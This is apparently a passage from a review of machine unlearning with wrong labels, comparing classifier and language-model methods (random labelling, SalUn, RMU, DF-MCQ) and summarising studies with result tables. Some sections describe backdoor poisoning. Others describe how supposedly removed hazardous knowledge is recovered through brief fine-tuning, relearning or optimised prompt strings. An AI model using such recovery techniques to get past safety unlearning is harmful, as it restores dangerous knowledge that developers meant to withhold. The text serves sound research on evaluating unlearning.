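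For scattered photographs, the useful comparison is between each forgotten photograph and others not used in training. A network that retains information about a particular frog photograph might represent it more like a training photograph than a new one, and a probe could test for that difference. This would be membership inference using the network's internal representations instead of its output probabilities.

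Relearning can also test whether a memory remains. Dehghani and colleagues describe work by Siddiqui and others in which further training on the retain set alone reversed the unlearning of individual examples, without access to the forgotten ones. Such a recovery is evidence of remaining memory only if accuracy rises above that of a retrained network. Suppose wrong labels have pushed accuracy on the 100 photographs down to zero. Ordinary training on the other 49,900 would probably bring it back to about 95 percent, because the network relearns what frogs look like in general. If accuracy instead returned to 100 percent, the last five photographs would be ones that a network normally gets right only if it has trained on them. The wrong labels would then have hidden the memory of those photographs without removing it.

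## Damage to similar data and failure on mislabelled data

If wrong labels teach a network something false, it should also start making mistakes on the photographs it was meant to retain. An average over the 49,900 retained photographs can hide these mistakes, because most of them look nothing like the forgotten ones.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, therefore compare an unlearned network with a retrained one image by image. They check whether the gap depends on how closely an image's representation resembles those of the forgotten images. They call damage to other images *collateral forgetting* if retraining would not have caused it. When they made a network forget the handwritten digit 9, the digits with representations closest to the 9s lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. This happened with both random labels and gradient ascent.

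### How the damage spreads

Their proof for random labels concerns logistic regression, a model with two classes and no encoder. The model scores an example by taking a weighted sum of its features x. The score is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero when the model gives both classes equal probability. At every training step, each forgotten example gets a new label chosen at random, with both classes equally likely.

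A step on a forgotten example x_f can only add a multiple of x_f to the weights or subtract one. If x_f is the only forgotten example, the score of any retained example x_q therefore changes in proportion:

change for x_q = (x_q · x_f) / ‖x_f‖² × change for x_f

Suppose both lists have length 1, and the random labels lower the forgotten example's score from 6 to 0. A retained example's score then falls by 4.8 if its dot product with the forgotten example is 0.8, but by only 0.6 if the dot product is 0.1. With several forgotten examples, the effect depends on how much of x_q one can build by adding multiples of them.

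The full result has a second term for *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. It assumes that the model has at least as many features as examples, and that the original and retrained models both fit the retained examples exactly. Under these assumptions, retraining leaves the score of x_q the same, so the whole change counts as damage.

Training on the entire retain set at the same time eventually repairs the scores of the retained examples. But a new photograph that resembles the forgotten ones may still score differently than it would under a retrained model, because the retained examples do not fully determine how the model treats the features that the new and forgotten photographs share.

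The formula does not depend on whether the new label is false. Anything that changes the score of a forgotten example also changes the scores of its neighbours, so the proof explains why damage spreads but does not show that wrong labels in particular cause it. Dolgova and Stich prove a similar result for gradient ascent in linear regression.

Their measurements on deep networks lead to the same conclusion. They made a ResNet-56 forget half of the training photographs of couches in CIFAR-100 and measured accuracy, in percent, over five runs:

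| Method | Retained couches | Forgotten couches | Test couches | All test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Random labelling | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| SalUn | 81.2 | 67.2 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
| More training on the retain set | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 | 67.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |

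Random labelling lowered accuracy on the retained couches by about 11 points, compared with about five for retained photographs in general. On couches the network had never seen, it did no worse than retraining. SalUn did more damage to both groups of couches. But the largest losses came from gradient ascent and influence unlearning, neither of which uses wrong labels. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would change without the forgotten examples. Its accuracy on all test photographs is within a point of retraining, so averages can be misleading.

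Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found the same pattern when deleting whole classes. Many methods preserved overall accuracy on the retained classes but lost more accuracy on the 2, 5 or 10 percent of retained photographs closest to the forgotten class. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), SalUn and several methods that don't use wrong labels made a network forget aquarium fish, and accuracy fell most on the four other kinds of fish. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that proximity has a similar effect in language models.

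Ha and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no retained data. They alter a forgotten photograph slightly, usually until the original network no longer recognises it, and take that network's probabilities for the altered picture. Then they remove the forgotten class and rescale the rest, and the unlearned network should match the result. If the forgotten class is "frog" and the original network gave 40 percent to "frog", 36 to "cat" and 24 to "bird", the unlearned network should give 60 percent to "cat" and 40 to "bird". A method that trains towards equal probabilities for all classes scores badly. But the measure does not involve a retrained network, so it may also penalise changes that retraining would have made.

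### When the labels were wrong to begin with

Some loss of accuracy is normal when a model forgets correctly labelled photographs, and people can disagree about how much is too much. Mislabelled photographs make a clearer test because removing their influence should *raise* accuracy. A method that only adds errors should therefore fail.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) built the interclass confusion test on this idea in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. Before training, the tester swaps the labels of, say, equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, which makes the network confuse cats and dogs in test photographs too. An unlearning method then has to undo that confusion. A network trained without the swapped examples would confuse cats and dogs no more than usual, so any extra confusion that remains shows that the unlearning is incomplete, though passing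 the test does not prove that it is complete.

The test counts swaps between the two classes separately from other errors. A network that guesses at random among ten classes gets 90 percent of cats wrong but labels only 10 percent of them as dogs, so a useless classifier can still make few swaps.

In an extreme case, the tester swaps the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. The original network then cannot learn to tell them apart, because each animal is equally likely to carry either label. A network retrained after the mislabelled examples are deleted can learn the difference, because all the remaining labels are correct. To match the retrained network, an unlearning method would have to add an ability that the original network never had.

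Goel and colleagues also gave the same number of examples random wrong labels. The network memorised these, but the test on unseen photographs could not detect an effect like that of the swaps. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute the difference to regularity. A network can learn a systematic error from a few examples and apply it to others, but random errors share no pattern, so the damage stays mostly with the mislabelled examples. Random labelling is therefore less likely to teach the network a false rule about frogs. Boundary Unlearning, which picks a plausible wrong class for each photograph, might give many frogs the same wrong label and so come closer to a systematic error.

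Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, ran a confusion test on a method that uses wrong targets. They trained a ResNet on five CIFAR-10 classes with 100 photographs each, and swapped the labels of 50 photographs in each of two classes. They then tried several methods, including their own SCRUB and the untrained teacher of Chundawat and colleagues. The table converts their averages into numbers of errors on the 200 test photographs from the two confused classes:

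| Network | All errors | Swaps between the two classes | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 92 | 20 |
| Retrained | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| More training on the retain set | 104 | 79 | 25 |
| Untrained teacher | 95 | 27 | 68 |
| SCRUB | 38 | 20 | 18 |

The untrained teacher reduced the swaps by 65, almost to the level of retraining. Total errors fell by only 17, because the network moved most of the photographs that were no longer swapped to a third class, which was also wrong. This result partly supports both sides. The wrong targets largely removed the false association from the network's answers, but they gave the network little of the ability that it would have gained from retraining.

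### A fifth of the labels corrupted

Jang and colleagues tested for this kind of recovery in their main experiment. They mislabelled a random 20 percent of CIFAR-10's training photographs, trained a ResNet-18 on all the data, and then used each method to make the model forget the mislabelled photographs without using the rest. Random labelling, Boundary Unlearning and SalUn failed to restore the lost test accuracy and caused further errors on the mislabelled photographs. Gradient ascent and the task vector improved accuracy slightly at first, but it then declined. Their own method, InvWNN, improved accuracy the most and kept most of the gain.

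They repeated the test with two newer networks, on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and only InvWNN and the task vector raised test accuracy. Gradient ascent uses no false labels but did not raise it, so avoiding false labels was not enough.

Random labels cannot correct such errors by themselves. Suppose a photograph of a frog is mislabelled "truck". If the engineer draws a new label every epoch from the nine classes other than "truck", "frog" comes up one time in nine, as often as "ship" or "horse". The training moves the network away from "truck", but no more towards "frog" than towards any other class. The network can only get the right answer from what it has learned about other frogs, and training on the corrupted photographs alone does not strengthen that knowledge.

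We also can't tell from the failure whether the network has kept the false label, because it may have lost "truck" without learning another label. Jang and colleagues mapped how accuracy varies with the weights in a small network. Random labelling and Boundary Unlearning moved the weights towards a region where test accuracy was high but the network still gave many of the false labels, so the old errors partly survived, at least in this network.

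Their comparison on clean data shows a different kind of damage. Random labelling matched the retrained model's error on the forgotten half of CIFAR-10, so an engineer who checked only those photographs would have concluded that the method worked. But its accuracy was about eight points lower than the retrained model's on test photographs, and on the retained half it was 91.0 percent, against 99.9 after retraining. InvWNN, which teaches no false labels, did little better, with 92.2 percent on the retained half, so much of the loss probably comes from unlearning half the data without seeing the other half.

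### Random labels alongside correct ones

Access to the correctly labelled data changes the result. *Forget or Fine-tune* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared five methods for repairing a ResNet-18 whose mislabelled training examples are already known. Its version of random labelling draws new labels from all classes, then trains for ten epochs on the relabelled and correctly labelled examples together. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the false labels came from similar-looking classes. Food-101N contains about 310,000 food photographs, an estimated 20 percent of them mislabelled. The table shows test accuracy, in percent, for four of the methods.

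| Network | CIFAR-10 | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the labels | 89.4 | 71.3 |
| Retrained without the mislabelled examples | 93.3 | 74.2 |
| Gradient ascent on the mislabelled examples | 89.5 | 71.2 |
| More training on the correct labels | 92.8 | 72.8 |
| Random labelling | 92.4 | 73.1 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 72.9 |

Random labelling recovered most of the lost accuracy in both cases, and on Food-101N it took 41 minutes, compared with 422 for retraining. The claim that wrong labels cannot help with mislabelled data is therefore too broad. But further training on the correct labels did about as well without any random labels, so the correct labels probably explain most of the recovery. Random labels made a clearer difference when the errors depended on the content of each image. With 30 percent of CIFAR-100 mislabelled in this way, accuracy was 65.1 percent after random labelling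 and 61.4 percent after further training on the correct labels alone.

Santana and Cordeiro measured accuracy and running time but ran no membership tests. A network may classify new photographs well and still retain the false labels of the photographs it was trained on.

They also found cases where the retrained model is a poor standard. When they replaced 60 percent of CIFAR-10's training images with arbitrarily labelled images from CIFAR-100, a network trained on the full mixture scored 95.1 percent on test images. Retraining without the CIFAR-100 images lowered this to 91.0 percent, so if accuracy is the aim, it is better here not to unlearn them. They suggest that the network had learned useful features from these images despite their arbitrary labels.

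### Healing a poisoned network

Attackers create some false labels deliberately. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker adds a small mark, such as a few white pixels in a corner, to some training images and gives them all the same false label. The network learns to give that label to any image with the mark. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, give the example of a car's vision system that classifies a marked stop sign as a green light. Removing that error is not enough if the system then classifies the sign as a speed limit. They call a repair *healing* if the network then gives the marked image its correct label.

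They argue that methods which induce errors are unlikely to heal. A student that imitates an untrained teacher learns to be uncertain about the marked stop sign, because the teacher's outputs don't favour the label "stop sign". They offer this as a hypothesis, but there is some evidence for it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found that the untrained teacher did poorly on both backdoors and swapped labels. They give the same explanation, that random outputs conflict with the goal of producing correct ones.

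Jang and colleagues marked 20 percent of CIFAR-10's training photographs with a backdoor trigger, and the network then gave about 93 percent of the marked photographs the attacker's label. Gradient ascent and the task vector restored many correct answers, while the three wrong-label methods led to new mistakes.

SSD can heal a poisoned network without correct labels by weakening the weights that matter far more for the marked images than for the rest. Once those weights no longer connect the mark to the false label, the network can classify the image by its other features, which it learned from clean examples. Goel and colleagues found a few such weights for a backdoor but not for swapped classes, where SSD failed completely. Schoepf and colleagues report average scores of 18 for the poisoned networks, 83 after SSD and 94 after their improved version of it, where 100 means healing as complete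 as retraining with all the poison removed.

Retraining after removing only the known poisoned images averaged just 41, because in these experiments the operator had usually found only part of the poison. In Goel and colleagues' tests, 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs carried the mark, and retraining did not help until the operator had found at least 80 percent of them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise says that a retrained model is not the gold standard when manipulated data may remain in the retain set.

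With only two classes, the conflict between inducing errors and correcting them can disappear. Goel and colleagues also used tissue scans that either contain cancer or do not. If the given label is wrong, the other one must be right, so moving away from the given label leads to the correct answer. SCRUB, which had failed on backdoors with many classes, did well here. By the same logic, random labelling that always picks a class other than the given one would assign every mislabelled scan its correct label. The untrained teacher pushes the model towards a probability of one half for each class, and it still did poorly until the operator had found most of the poison.

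### Three purposes, three measures

Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that no single measure of forgetting suits every use. To remove a bias, they want the highest possible error on the forget set, because its labels represent predictions the model should never make. To resolve confusion, they want fewer errors on the confused classes. For privacy, the error on the forget set should match the error after retraining.

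Kurmanji and colleagues' results show that removing a bias and protecting privacy conflict. SCRUB pushes the error on forgotten data as high as it can, which would be better for removing a bias. But after a ResNet had forgotten 100 CIFAR-10 photographs from one class, a membership attack could distinguish them from unseen photographs 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a retrained network. Kurmanji and colleagues then went back to an earlier stage of the unlearning, where the error on the forgotten photographs was closest to the final network's error on new photographs of that class. The attack's success rate dropped to 59 percent.

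A defender of misprediction can therefore answer that the method was never meant for correction. Graves and colleagues wanted to protect private records, whose labels are normally right, from an attacker. Whether random labels can undo the effect of a frog labelled "truck" has little bearing on that aim. An engineer who knows the right labels can also train on them, as Cha and colleagues did to correct a network's mistakes. This is a good answer to the experiments on mislabelled data, unless someone recommends the method for repairing a network.

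The defender can also accept the damage in exchange for privacy. Kurmanji and colleagues allow that users may give up some accuracy for a reliable defence against membership inference, and Goel and colleagues consider some loss unavoidable when the deleted data were correct. But retraining already includes the loss that comes from having less data. In the clean-data test of Jang and colleagues, random labelling lost a further eight points, which would be justified only if it protected privacy better than retraining does, or at least saved enough computation. The loss also mainly affects photographs that resemble the forgotten ones. In a face recognition system, these might show people who never agreed to a less accurate service but look like the person who asked to be forgotten.

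## Wrong answers and noise in language models

A network can recognise a frog in a photograph it never trained on, but a language model that never read where a minor historian was born can usually only guess. A language model retrained without such a fact would therefore be unable to answer, much as in class deletion. Both sides of the dispute expect a model that has forgotten the fact to fail on the question, but they disagree about how it should fail and whether the fact is still in the weights. Retraining a large model just for comparison is usually far too expensive, so many tests don't include a retrained model.

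Language models write one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The loss on an answer y to a question x adds up the cross-entropy of its tokens:

ℓ(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A developer makes a wrong label by replacing the correct answer with other text. For example, the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, but a wrong label might give his birthplace as Vienna. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three common variants. Random labelling gives each question a random but sensible answer. Random mapping shuffles the real answers among the questions, so the question about Wattenbach might get someone else's birthplace. The third variant replaces every answer with "I don't know".

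"Who's Harry Potter", which Eldan and Russinovich proposed in 2023, chooses the wrong text less arbitrarily. The developer trains a copy of the model further on the text to be forgotten, checks which tokens have become more probable, and shifts the original probabilities the other way:

p′ = p − α · (p_copy − p)

If the original model gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.9, the new value is 0.3 when α = 1. The developer then trains the model on tokens drawn from p′. This method applies the task-vector subtraction to probabilities instead of weights.

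### Steering activations towards a random vector

*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning*, or RMU, needs no wrong answer at all. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to remove hazardous knowledge. The developer picks one layer of the model and a random vector u of length one, then trains the model to represent every forgotten text in that layer by a multiple of u:

L = (average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set) + α · (average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set)

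Here h(x) is the text's representation in the chosen layer and h₀(x) is its representation in the original model. The number c sets the length of the target, and α sets how strongly the training protects other texts.

Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain why this spoils the answers. Suppose the training succeeds, so that every token in a forgotten text has the representation c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error. If g stands for the remaining layers and W for the final one, the scores for the next token are:

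W · g(c·u + ε) ≈ W · g(c·u) + (a random term that depends on ε)

The first part is the same for every question, so the scores contain almost no information about the question. Dang and colleagues expected this to lower the model's confidence and lead to wrong or nonsensical text. They checked this on 3,260 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. For each of the 30 tokens in the model's reply, they recorded the highest score any token received. After RMU, these scores were lower and closer together than in the original model, as they predicted.

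RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 63.7 to 28.8 percent on the biology questions, where guessing gives about 25. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, accuracy fell only from 58.1 to 56.8 percent. But the training changed the weights of just three layers, the last of them layer 7, so whatever the later layers had stored about biology was still there. In this setting, RMU seems to work mainly by preventing the forgotten texts from reaching those later layers in a usable form.

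The same effect hinders automated attacks that search for a prompt by measuring how the loss changes with each word. If the representation is c·u regardless of the words, changing a word hardly affects the loss. Dang and colleagues count this as robustness. It does make the knowledge harder to reach, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Unlearning or obfuscation

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, raise the same objection for language models that Jang and colleagues raised for classifiers. They call it *obfuscation* when a method hides a fact by adding false or irrelevant ones, and they try to separate this from unlearning with a formal definition. They describe a model's knowledge as a network of links such as "Wattenbach, born in, Rantzau", and measure the model's uncertainty about the last item by its entropy H:

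unlearning: H(model after the method) ≈ H(model trained without the fact)

obfuscation: H(model after the method) < H(model trained without the fact)

They reason that false passages move probability from Rantzau to a handful of other towns. A model divided evenly between four towns has an entropy of 1.39, whereas one that considers a hundred towns equally likely has an entropy of 4.61. The model also keeps its link to Rantzau, so it may give that answer again if a question rules out the false towns. They also expect a model that has unlearned the answer to decline the question, because a well-trained chat model does so when it lacks the information.

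The definition concerns only the model's outputs, however, so matching entropy is necessary for unlearning but, as with classifiers, cannot prove it.

Sun and colleagues use three kinds of question. An open question asks where Wattenbach was born. A yes-or-no question names a town, either Rantzau or another, and asks whether he was born there. A multiple-choice question puts the true answer among false ones, including one from the obfuscating passages. Open questions alone can't distinguish a hidden fact from a missing one, because the model gives a wrong answer in both cases.

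Their own method is DF-MCQ, short for "distribution flattening" with multiple-choice questions. The model to be changed first writes 20 passages about the person, and a language model turns these into 300 to 400 questions with several options each. The developer then trains the model to give all the options the same probability:

L = Σ KL(P(c | x) ‖ equal probabilities) + Σ KL(P(c | x′) ‖ P_original(c | x′))

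Here c is an option, x is a question about the person, and x′ is a question about somebody else. Nobody has to know the right answers. The target is essentially the one Chundawat and colleagues obtained from an untrained teacher.

The main experiment tested methods for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget ten people from Wikipedia, two at a time. The comparison method, WHP+, is an obfuscation method derived from "Who's Harry Potter". It trains the model on passages about other people with the names replaced. All figures are percentages except the entropy.

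| | Original model | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an open question | 0 | 9.2 | 92.7 |
| Answers "yes" when the statement is true | 100 | 100 | 77.6 |
| Answers "yes" when it is false | 47.7 | 100 | 65.5 |
| Picks the right option out of five | 74.3 | 36.7 | 18.9 |
| Entropy over the five options (at most 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Picks the right option on related facts to be kept | 76.7 | 73.1 | 63.2 |

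After WHP+, the model usually answered open questions confidently but wrongly, such as by saying that the Italian writer Benedetto Varchi was born in New York. It also placed the village of Rantzau in New York State, so the false facts affected a question it should still have answered correctly. On multiple-choice questions it did much better than guessing, though its accuracy varied widely between pairs of people. For one pair, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

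Sun and colleagues also treat the 100 percent "yes" rate on true statements as a failure of WHP+. But the model also said yes to every false statement, so its answers don't distinguish true statements from false ones. The only sign of a difference was its slightly lower entropy on the true statements, 0.43 against 0.46 to 0.48.

### A flat distribution and a refusal

The multiple-choice result is the least informative evidence for DF-MCQ, because the method trains the model to give equal probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The other two formats are a better test. The training contained no refusals, but the model began to refuse open questions. When Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, it refused 88 percent of them. They suggest that removing the knowledge is the easiest way for the training to equalize the probabilities of so many answers at once.

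The model might instead have learned to treat two names as unfamiliar while keeping the facts about them. The second term of the loss encourages the model to treat these two names differently, since it keeps the answers about everyone else unchanged. Sun and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person, so the refusals partly result from this tuning. They trained only small matrices added to the original weights, so removing the matrices restores the original model.

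On yes-or-no questions, the model still agreed with true statements more often than with false ones. The gap was 12 percentage points, but this may mean little because there were only 23 true statements, so each counts for more than four points. When Sun and colleagues used false statements taken from DF-MCQ's own training questions, the gap shrank to three points.

The flat distribution also does not quite fit Sun and colleagues' own definition. A model that had never read about Wattenbach might still guess from his name that he was born in Germany, and they acknowledge that names suggest nationalities. That model's entropy would be below the maximum, but DF-MCQ reached the maximum for all five pairs. Golatkar and colleagues had found the same kind of excess in classifiers after random labelling.

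Sun and colleagues did not run a relearning test or a comparison with a retrained model, either of which might have decided between the two explanations. Their results show that DF-MCQ hides facts from more kinds of question than WHP+ does, but whether it removes them is still open. They see "no clear boundary" between obfuscation and unlearning, and argue that obfuscation with unlimited false passages would eventually remove the facts too.

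### More leaks after wrong answers

Chen and colleagues did have a retrained model, a copy of Llama-3.2-3B that they fine-tuned on news articles alone. They fine-tuned another copy on the same articles and on the energy company Enron's emails, which a US regulator had made public. They then tried 19 methods of making this second copy unlearn a fifth of the personal details in the emails. The table shows how often, in percent, each model produced the correct detail when asked directly, when given some examples in the prompt, and after brief training on 50 samples.

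| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | Brief further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 |
| Random labelling | 12.3 | 37.3 | 65.9 |
| Random mapping | 30.7 | 38.1 | 25.9 |
| Random mapping, with retained data | 40.7 | 36.1 | 65.1 |
| "I don't know" | 16.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 |
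| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 |

After random mapping, the model gave out the correct detail two to three times as often as it had before unlearning. Training on "I don't know" also made direct leaks slightly more common. Chen and colleagues write that random labelling had this effect too, but their figures show that leaks fell slightly for direct questions and rose only when the prompt contained examples.

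The original model's results suggest a reason. Fifty samples raised its rate from 14.5 to 60.6 percent, so it must have stored many details that it did not produce when asked directly. Random mapping trains the model to answer this type of question with real personal details, which may have brought out the old associations faster than the wrong pairings could replace them.

Direct leaks increased in some tests but fell in others. With the older GPT-2-Large, random mapping cut them from 11 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, and random labelling cut them to zero. But with examples in the prompt, the rate after random labelling was 53 to 61 percent, compared with 39 percent for the original GPT-2 model. In a test on the birthplaces and birth dates of invented authors, random mapping cut direct leaks from 42 to 11 percent.

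The figures after further training should also be compared with the retrained model's. On GPT-2-Large, the retrained model reached 42 percent, almost as much as the original model's 47, although it had not been trained on the emails. Business email addresses are often based on a person's name, which may be why so many could be guessed. On Llama, the retrained model reached only 13 percent, so the 66 percent after random labelling is good evidence that the details were still stored. The 26 percent for random mapping is probably a fluke. It rose to 62 percent when half of the details were to be forgotten, and Chen and colleagues call this measure unstable.

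RMU came closest to retraining, but at a high price. The model's score on questions about the retained news fell from 27 to 8.

Four fifths of the personal details were not on the list to be forgotten, but the methods affected them almost as much as the listed ones. After random mapping, for instance, the model gave out 30.7 percent of the listed details and 28.3 percent of the unlisted ones. After gradient ascent, both figures were below 0.5 percent. The training evidently changed how the model responds to a whole type of question, because erasing the listed facts one at a time should have left the unlisted ones as they were.

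### Misfires on harmless questions

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare a learned response of this kind to a backdoor. RMU connects the words of the forget set with a random vector, much as a backdoor connects a mark with a false label. A harmless question that contains one of those words may then produce the same disruption, although nobody intends the words to work as triggers.

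They tested this by giving Zephyr-7B general-knowledge questions from MMLU after it had unlearned the WMDP material. In each question they replaced one of the *wrong* options with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes Covid-19 and a frequent term in the forget set. The correct option stayed the same, so the questions should not have become harder. Accuracy still fell relative to the original model, by 19 percent after RMU, by 20 to 30 percent after two of its variants, and by 28 to 58 percent after six methods based on preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others.

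A model that had never read about viruses would have no reason to fail a history question because one of the wrong options names a virus. The experiment therefore shows that unlearning added an association that retraining would not produce, which is the "false knowledge" half of the objection. Dang and colleagues also say that the methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. These failures cannot establish that, because a model could lose the knowledge and gain the association at the same time.

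Their remedy adds a little random noise to the representations that the model has to reproduce for retained texts, to make the model less sensitive to single words. This restored about a third of the lost accuracy for RMU and 82 percent for one of its variants. They say the remedy does not erase the hidden knowledge either and only blurs the boundary around the trigger.

### Some facts back, others held out

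If a method has taught a model to withhold a whole type of fact, then training it to state some of those facts again should bring back the rest. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this idea. Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which the year was 1949 and a model learned that instead. If unlearning had removed the fact, the weights left in the two worlds would not differ in any predictable way:

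I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The correct answer is Y, the trained weights are θ, the unlearning method is U, and I is again the mutual information.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some does not help anyone guess the others.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, with their correct answers.
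4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

In an ordinary relearning test, a model may score well because it learned the answers during retraining. Here, the retraining leaves out the facts being tested, and the model can't work them out from the facts it does see. For example, the release date of *Pac-Man* doesn't help it work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If the model gives the held-out answers again after retraining, they must have been in its weights already.

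It is hard to find facts that are independent of each other. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model may still be able to infer a forgotten fact from related ones. To avoid such overlap, Deeb and Roger discarded every WMDP question that resembled another, which left 785 of 3,260.

They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, and training on wrong answers. For the last of these they wrote out each false option as a statement, such as "The WHO was founded in 1949", and trained the model on it. They measured success by a recovery rate:

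recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three methods for facts the model had learned in its original training, which were dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge and the reduced WMDP set. The rate slightly overstates recovery because the questions have four options and some answers can be guessed. If the original model scores 64 percent, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 39 percent. After correcting for guessing, a rate of 88 percent would mean that about 80 percent of the knowledge came back. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25 percent, retraining restored high accuracy on the held-out dates.

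The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had recently taught the model. The recovery rate stayed high after RMU but was below 35 percent after gradient ascent and after training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached up to 31 percent accuracy after the same retraining, so there was little sign that the birthdays remained after those two methods. Of these experiments, this is the clearest case of wrong answers appearing to remove a fact. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to undo. They first reported the opposite result, but a reviewer's question led them to discover that some names in their list appeared twice with different birthdays.

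The contrast matters for benchmarks in which a model is taught invented facts and then made to forget them, such as the one with the invented authors. Success on these benchmarks may be little evidence that a method works on facts from the original training. Failing to recover a fact also doesn't prove that it was removed. If each fact were hidden in a different way, retraining on some would not uncover the others. To check whether their test could find well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays dropped to 35 percent, although the weights that stored them had not changed. Retraining on some of the birthdays brought accuracy on the held-out ones back to 83 percent.

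### When the test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, question whether facts that look independent really are. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before the invented authors were made up, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about them. Its accuracy on other questions from the same collection improved significantly, even though it had no earlier knowledge of them to recover. The questions must share some pattern that helps a model pick the right option, so a recovery test that uses them would make unlearning look worse than it is.

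They raise a similar doubt about attacks that place an automatically optimised string of text before each question. One such attack reached about 55 percent accuracy on some 1,300 biology questions with four options. Storing that many answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, and a string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500, so the string had enough room for them. This doesn't show that the string taught the model anything, because the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions and nothing in its construction supplied the other answers.

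The objection has less force against Deeb and Roger. For the birthdays, they ran the control that Feng and colleagues ask for, on a model that had never learned the facts. They had no such model for the older facts, so some of that recovery could come from shared patterns, but probably not most of it, since they had chosen the facts to avoid overlap. Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Łucki and others, in which a model answered 29.9 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly after RMU. Further training on five examples from outside the forget set raised this to 62.4 percent, close to the original 64.4. This recovery is hard to explain as teaching, because five unrelated examples cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions.

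The answer format also makes a large difference. With the optimised string, a model got 53.9 percent of the biology questions right when it chose a letter, but only 26.3 percent when it wrote the answer out. Further training also restored the ability to pick the right letter in models that had unlearned by a preference method, but their accuracy recovered much less when Feng and colleagues scored the full text of each option. They recommend reporting results in several formats and stating how much information a test could add to the model.

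Deeb and Roger also tested with multiple-choice questions, so their 88 percent figure may overstate how much a user could get the model to write. But by their definition, a fact the model recovers in only one format was still in the weights.

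## Whether better-chosen targets meet the objection

The objection that wrong labels teach false knowledge applies to labelling a photograph of a cat "truck". It applies less well to an accurate target, which, if retraining is the standard, is whatever a retrained model would output. Suppose a model retrained without the photograph assigns 80 percent to "cat", 15 percent to "dog" and 5 percent to the other eight classes combined. The original network, which trained on the photograph, assigns 99 percent to "cat". An engineer could train the original network towards the retrained model's probabilities instead of towards "truck".

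Such a list of probabilities is a *soft target*. As with a single label, training pushes each score by the target probability minus the current one. The small probabilities in this table are invented:

| Class | Network now | Soft target | Push from the soft target | Push from the label "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.990 | 0.80 | −0.190 | −0.990 |
| Dog | 0.006 | 0.15 | +0.144 | −0.006 |
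| Truck | 0.001 | 0.01 | +0.009 | +0.999 |
| Other seven | 0.003 | 0.04 | +0.037 | −0.003 |

The wrong label pushes "cat" down about five times as hard as the soft target does, and pushes "dog" slightly in the wrong direction. The difference matters even more once the network's probabilities match the soft target. The soft target then exerts no push, but the label "truck" still pushes "cat" down by 0.80 and "truck" up by 0.99. Drawing a new wrong label every epoch stops the network from favouring "truck", but the push on "cat" at this point is still −0.80.

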